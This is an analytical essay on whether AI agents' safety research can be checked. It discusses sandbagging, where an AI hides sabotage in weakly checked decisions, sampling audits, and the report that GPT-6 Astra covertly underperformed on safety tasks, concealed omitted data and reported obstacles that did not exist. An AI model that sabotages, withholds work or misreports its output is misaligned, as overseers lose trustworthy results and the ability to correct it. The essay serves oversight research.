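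Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines eight main claims about misalignment, one of which is that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the new models, and tests of the finished models. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on the first and last of these, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. Whether the four grounds together support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

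Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would make the tests of the new models less informative, and would probably also weaken the evidence from earlier models, because Anthropic learned about those partly through similar tests. METR (2026) had raised this concern in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which could easily share blind spots with the models it reviews.

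Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this part of the assessment for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

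The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement on the rating. If a model is safe because of how Anthropic trained it, the next model may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, that reason will no longer hold as models improve. Someone who compared only the two ratings would think the reviewers had confirmed the assessment, although they had rejected much of its support.

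Their check was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing. METR's other autumn investigation, into how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, drew on much more internal data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive. Outside readers could therefore see the investigators' conclusions but couldn't check most of the data behind them.

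### Training on tasks people can check

If people can't reliably reward good safety assessments, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might teach it what makes models honest, and so make it good at designing new honesty experiments.

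They doubt that anyone could tell whether this had worked. The training can only be as good as the tests the agent learns to predict. If those tests measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, the agent will learn to predict that instead of honesty. And if people could measure how well the agent designs experiments, they wouldn't need the substitute task.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is fuzzy but fairly easy to judge, so developers can train models directly on human feedback about it. Models' skill at writing therefore may not show that training on checkable tasks also produces fuzzy abilities. Epoch AI's trials also suggest that skill carries over unevenly, since two models with similar benchmark scores performed very differently on real work.

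Researchers can resolve part of this doubt by testing agents on problems whose answers the researchers know but the agents don't, such as questions that scientists settled after the agents' training data ends. To test whether agents can combine evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having them forecast related events. Suppose an agent gives each of five events a 10% chance. The chance that all five happen is 1 in 100,000 if the events are independent, but 10% if a single cause would bring about all of them. A large set of past events would show whether agents can tell such cases apart.

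Carlsmith is more hopeful, because scientists and businesses also want AI to do work that is hard to judge. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, and their methods may also work for alignment. But he notes that errors in other fields usually do less harm, and that companies might solve the problem too late, with models so capable that scheming is a bigger danger. Success in other fields would be good evidence that agents can assess research in general, but weaker evidence that they can assess the safety of a new kind of model, where the relevant mistake may be one that nobody has made before.

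### Splitting an assessment into parts

Scalable oversight helps people judge the difficult task itself. One method is to split the task into questions that people can answer. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a conclusion until they narrow their disagreement to one crucial step, and a person judges only that step.

Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about splitting safety assessments into smaller questions. One is that some of the smaller questions will still require judgment. An assessor might have to decide how far results from a model that researchers deliberately made deceptive apply to a model that they didn't. Experts may disagree about this as much as they did about the original question. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

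Their other doubt is about combining the answers. A mathematical proof is valid if each of its steps is valid, but in the invented example of ten papers, a person could judge every paper correctly and still estimate the risk at 0.01% when the right answer was 2.2%. The error lies in how the papers relate to each other, so no question about a single paper would reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

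An assessor could at least ask about the relationship. One agent could list assumptions that several papers share, another could argue that the list is incomplete, and people could estimate how likely each assumption is to be false. Engineers who write safety arguments have proposed recording such relationships in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain claims depend on which others and how strongly. A reviewer could then see that the whole assessment depended on one assumption and ask for an experiment to test it, though the diagram wouldn't automatically produce the right numbers.

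Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to check. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, which would be scored by how well those predictions succeeded. People would have less to read and fewer relationships to consider. But the score measures how well the new results represent the old ones. If all the old papers rested on a false assumption, a condensed version could reproduce their mistake and still score highly.

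Carlsmith doubts that splitting up questions can always make up for missing expertise. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers trying to judge new research in string theory. They seem unlikely to succeed, even if the work is split into small pieces and AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might have just as much trouble judging research by a far more capable AI. But he points out that people first need only agents about as good as the best human alignment researchers, and the work of those agents should be much easier to judge.

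### Judging the agent instead of its output

People often accept work they can't check because they trust whoever produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and notes that most real judgments do both. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could easily have made it up.

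Researchers reading a colleague's paper usually know that the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so they look mainly for ordinary mistakes. They have less reason to assume this about an AI trained to win approval. Carlsmith proposes experiments on how models handle problems harder than those they trained on, and on what the models are trying to do. These experiments could supply some of the missing evidence about whether an AI is aiming for the right answer.

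This is the most promising of the three remedies when an output is too long or difficult to check, because people can reuse what they learn about an agent for everything it produces. But evidence that an agent is trying its best doesn't show that it is right. The physicists who believed in the aether were sincere but wrong, and the reviewers who missed most of the planted errors were sincere too. People would also need evidence that the agent is competent at the particular task.

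For routine experiments, a track record can show that the error rate is low. Three hundred independent cases with no errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Safety assessments can't provide such a record, since Anthropic has published only a handful of them, and the absence of a disaster so far doesn't show whether the risk was 0.01% or 2%. Alignment scores are a poor substitute because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to game the benchmarks.

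People can still build a record of how well an agent does the smaller tasks that make up an assessment, such as finding planted errors, recognising shared assumptions and forecasting related events. They could then give the agent more responsibility for the tasks it has done well, and have experts check the combined assessment. The record would be a guide to the agent's ordinary mistakes as long as it behaved the same way whether or not it thought people could check its work. Carlsmith describes a manager whose review process catches an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee hides on purpose. That process is good enough only if the manager has some other reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

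## What changes if the AI is trying to mislead

Sabotage in research means deliberately making the work worse or misleading while appearing to do it properly. An employee who hides bugs on purpose can study the review process first. Carlsmith argues that a manager who suspects sabotage needs to apply even stricter standards than they would to an employee who shapes the work to get a good rating.

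An AI that only wants approval is easier to expose than one that is scheming. If researchers give it an easy chance to cheat for a higher score, it will probably take it. A scheming AI can pass up that chance, because looking trustworthy may help its plan more than one good score. It also wants the faults in its work to survive later reviews and repeated experiments, while an AI that only wants approval has little reason to care whether someone finds them a year later. A missed fault is also likely to do more harm if the AI chose it to cause harm.

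Success in other fields also becomes less reassuring. Carlsmith points out that review in physics and biology has a good record but has rarely had to withstand much deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could do excellent biology while secretly doing poor alignment research, so good biology would be little evidence of good alignment research. The proposed experiments with string theory have the same weakness, because the AI may have no reason to mislead physicists about it. Even 300 clean results in a row would show only that honest errors are rare, because a saboteur could do good work until it reached a result it wanted to corrupt.

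### Good work that the AI holds back

A scheming AI can produce correct work and still mislead people by deliberately doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an agent could find a training method that closes 60% of the gap on deception but submits one that closes 20%. The tests would correctly show 20%, and repeating them, reading the code or hiring more reviewers would only confirm that figure.

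If $Y$ is the set of attempts the AI could make at task $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is the score of attempt $y$, then

$$R(x,y_{\text{submitted}}) \le \max_{y\in Y} R(x,y).$$

People want to know what an AI can do, but a check measures the work it submits, so even a perfect check gives only a lower bound on its ability. Lean can confirm a proof, but if an agent reports that it found none, Lean has nothing to check. An AI that holds back work usually just slows research down. When the task is to look for danger, it can also give false reassurance, because an auditor that finds a fault and keeps quiet writes the same report as one that found nothing.

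Training might get a model to produce better work that it is holding back. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has, existing training methods should get the model to do it, with rare exceptions. For example, suppose a model could make a blue banana appear on a computer, which is possible only by hacking it, but strongly prefers not to. According to the hypothesis, people who don't know how to hack the computer could probably still train the model to do it, because they can check whether the banana is there.

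The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability and the score pushes training towards it. Carlsmith quotes a podcast in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the example of a communist spy on the Manhattan Project who had to produce research to keep the job but could still pass secrets. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the spy's case is very different from a model's, because nobody was adjusting the spy's brain after each piece of work, whereas training does roughly that to a model.

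One problem with the hypothesis is that training can reward a good attempt only if the model makes one. If every attempt to hack a computer fails, and people don't know what a successful one looks like, they have nothing to reward. People who can do the task themselves can train the model on their own examples instead. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that this guarantees only that the model will do as well as the examples, and only if it is able to imitate them. A chess model trained on grandmasters' games may come to play like a grandmaster even if it could already play better. People most want AI research that is better than their own, and they have no examples of that to give.

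Carlsmith suggests that uncertainty might deter a model from failing on purpose, even at tasks where training can't force it to try. If the model fails on purpose at a task that people know how to do, they can train it on examples, which might change the goals it wants to protect. It would therefore want to hold back only on tasks that people can't do, but it may not know which those are, especially if people have help from other AI systems. Carlsmith is unsure whether this hypothesis is true. Redwood Research is also highly uncertain, and expects the difficulty to vary a lot between fields.

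### One weak check is enough

When an AI deliberately submits something wrong, it can choose where to put the fault. It can concentrate on hiding that one fault, while the person checking has to look every place a fault could be. Christiano, who is otherwise optimistic about checking, thinks this explains nearly all the cases in which checking is hard.

Suppose a research project contains 20 decisions, all equally likely to go wrong. For 18 of them, reviewers have a 95% chance of catching a fault. For the other two, they have a 10% chance. The chance of catching a fault that arises at random is

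$$\frac{18\times 0.95+2\times 0.10}{20}=86.5\%.$$

If an AI puts the fault in one of the two weak places, the share of faults that reviewers miss rises from 13.5% to 90%, even though the reviewers and their methods stay the same.

A misleading AI also changes which improvement to the review is best. The review would catch 90.1% of random faults if the 18 good checks improved from 95% to 99%, and 90.5% if the two weak ones improved from 10% to 50%. Someone worried about honest mistakes would choose whichever took less work. Against a saboteur who targets the weak checks, the first improvement does nothing, while the second raises the chance of catching the fault from 10% to 50%. Testing reviewers only on the average share of planted errors they catch would hide this difference.

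The 10% figure assumes that the AI knows which checks are weak. If it finds a weak one only half the time and otherwise picks a place at random, reviewers would catch about 48% of its faults. Keeping the checks secret therefore helps, although an AI could learn something about them by seeing which of its honest mistakes people correct.

Catching a fault also doesn't show that it was deliberate. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 300 contain an honest fault and 10 contain a fault that the AI deliberately placed where review is weak. Reviewers would catch about 260 of the honest faults and one of the deliberate ones, and they would probably correct that one as an ordinary mistake. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with full records could barely tell sabotaged research from honest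 research, and seemed to identify even less of the sabotage when the saboteur chose where to attack.

### Where each framing looks for sabotage

Someone who sorts tasks by how much judgment they need would expect the most dangerous sabotage in the choice of research direction, because an AI that steered a field towards a hopeless theory could waste years of work. They would leave that choice to people and delegate the routine decisions. If they sorted by verification cost instead, they would look for sabotage wherever checks are weak. That includes research directions, since experts often can't agree on which are good, but also small choices of data, settings and reporting that nobody checks closely.

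Bowkis and colleagues describe such choices in automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the model's behaviour and how to present the results, even though the task looks well defined. Each choice can look reasonable and still affect whether a test reveals a problem. The Portuguese feature is an innocent example, since a choice between two sensible ways of scoring a text changed the result by about six points.

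People argue about a proposed research direction before they spend money on it, but few will argue about why an agent excluded 40 of 2,000 conversations. Suppose one of the two weak checks in the invented project covers the research direction and the other covers excluded data. If people take back only the choice of direction, they will catch 90.5% of random faults in the remaining 19 decisions, but they will still have only a 10% chance of catching a fault that the AI deliberately puts in the excluded data.

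The possibility of sabotage therefore changes which tasks people can safely delegate:

| Task | If the AI makes only honest mistakes | If it may be misleading people |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated conjecture in Lean | Safe once people have checked the statement | Still safe, but failing to find a proof means little |
| Find faults in a model | Safe for faults that people can reproduce | Still safe for those, but a clean report means very little |
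| Train out a known fault | Safe with several hidden tests | Unsafe unless people also look for other changes to the model |
| Write a set of tests | Safe if people review a sample | Unsafe unless people work out for themselves what is missing |
| Make routine experimental choices | Safe if a track record shows few errors | Unsafe when the result affects a release |
| Write a safety assessment | Unsafe | Unsafe |

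The tasks that become unsafe to hand over are mostly ones where people were relying on a low average error rate. Lean proofs stay safe because the checker verifies every step, so a saboteur can't hide an error in an unchecked one. Training fixes are less safe than they look from their test scores, because tests for sycophancy, for example, wouldn't reveal an unrelated change the agent had made to the same model.

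Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about using AI systems that might be scheming. He is more hopeful about getting safe experimental or mathematical work from them than safe conceptual work, because people can check experiments and mathematics without trusting the AI. But he finds the idea frightening and thinks people should first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development. If they go ahead, they would also have to stop the AI from doing harm in other ways, such as copying itself elsewhere or manipulating the staff. He would want the arrangement to last only until the research let people rule out scheming in later models.

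### Checking a random sample

Tax authorities audit a few returns thoroughly in the hope of keeping the rest honest. Researchers could do the same with an expensive check. Suppose they apply one to a single randomly chosen decision in each invented project, and it catches 90% of faults. It has a 1 in 20 chance of landing on the decision that the AI has corrupted, so the overall chance of catching the fault is

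$$0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.10=14\%.$$

That is barely better than the original 10%. If the researchers know which two checks are weak and choose at random between them, the figure rises to 50% with the same number of resource-intensive checks. Randomness still matters, because the AI can't tell which of the two they will examine, but most of the improvement comes from knowing which checks are weak.

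Random sampling works better against sabotage that requires many faults than against sabotage that requires only one. If an AI had to corrupt 15 projects, researchers using the 14% check would catch at least one fault about 90% of the time. If one false result in a safety assessment would be enough, they would miss it 86% of the time. They should therefore check every result that could change a major decision and sample the rest.

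Whether sampling deters an AI depends on how much it has to lose. If people have a 14% chance of catching sabotage, the AI is deterred only if its loss when caught is more than about six times its gain when not caught. If people recognise only one in five of the faults they catch as deliberate, and just correct the others, the loss has to be about 31 times the gain. An AI might have a lot to lose, because sabotage by one copy would cast doubt on every other copy of the same model. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose.

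Sampling also requires a thorough check that works, and for a safety assessment there may not be one, however much effort reviewers put in. Sampling can't show that an AI held back better work either, because even the most thorough review of a mediocre result may find nothing wrong with it.

### Whether current models do this

In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also thought the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research might not be schemers, particularly if they arrived soon and resembled those models. To scheme, an AI must understand its situation, make plans and have long-term goals. An agent that works on one limited task at a time may not need all of these.

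Early tests supported this view. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 simulated safety research inside an AI company. The models had opportunities to sabotage the research, but the tests found no sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help, for example with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not being caught. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test.

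Anthropic has since tested models in a fictional alignment project where they could secretly change the work. Several intervened without permission but disclosed that they had. Contrived scenarios like this show what a model may do in an unusual situation, but not how often it does so in ordinary research.

The most direct evidence comes from ordinary work at OpenAI. From August 2026, some of its researchers complained that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles during safety research. One project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. In the experiment that followed, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research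 and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

Astra sometimes concealed what it had left out. When a researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, it omitted the reasoning and decided not to mention this in its summary. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests from employees' everyday use, its written reasoning showed that it decided to withhold help without saying so. The true rates could be higher, because Astra may not write down every such decision.

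OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. When OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where Astra explicitly decided to withhold help, the gap in the experiment was still 4.7 points. Excluding every case where Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. Those cases may also have been the most sensitive tasks, so the doubts may not have caused the poor work. But an instruction to be careful widened the original gap by half, which also suggests caution was the cause. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who describes the model as uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to get round safety restrictions. Neel Nanda replied that an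 aligned model would simply have told the user it didn't want to help.

There is good evidence that at least one current model has covertly done worse safety research without being told to, but little evidence that any current model does this as part of a long-term plan. The lack of evidence for a plan is only mildly reassuring. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI said it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, said the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows more signs of recognising tests, according to Zvi.

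The motive makes no difference to someone relying on an incomplete dataset, but it matters a great deal for predicting where the next omission will be. An overcautious model should hold back most on tasks that sound dangerous, and a scheming one where it expects people not to notice. OpenAI's experiment varied how the tasks sounded. Researchers could also vary how closely people appear to check the work and see whether the gap changes, though a model that recognised the experiment could behave well throughout.
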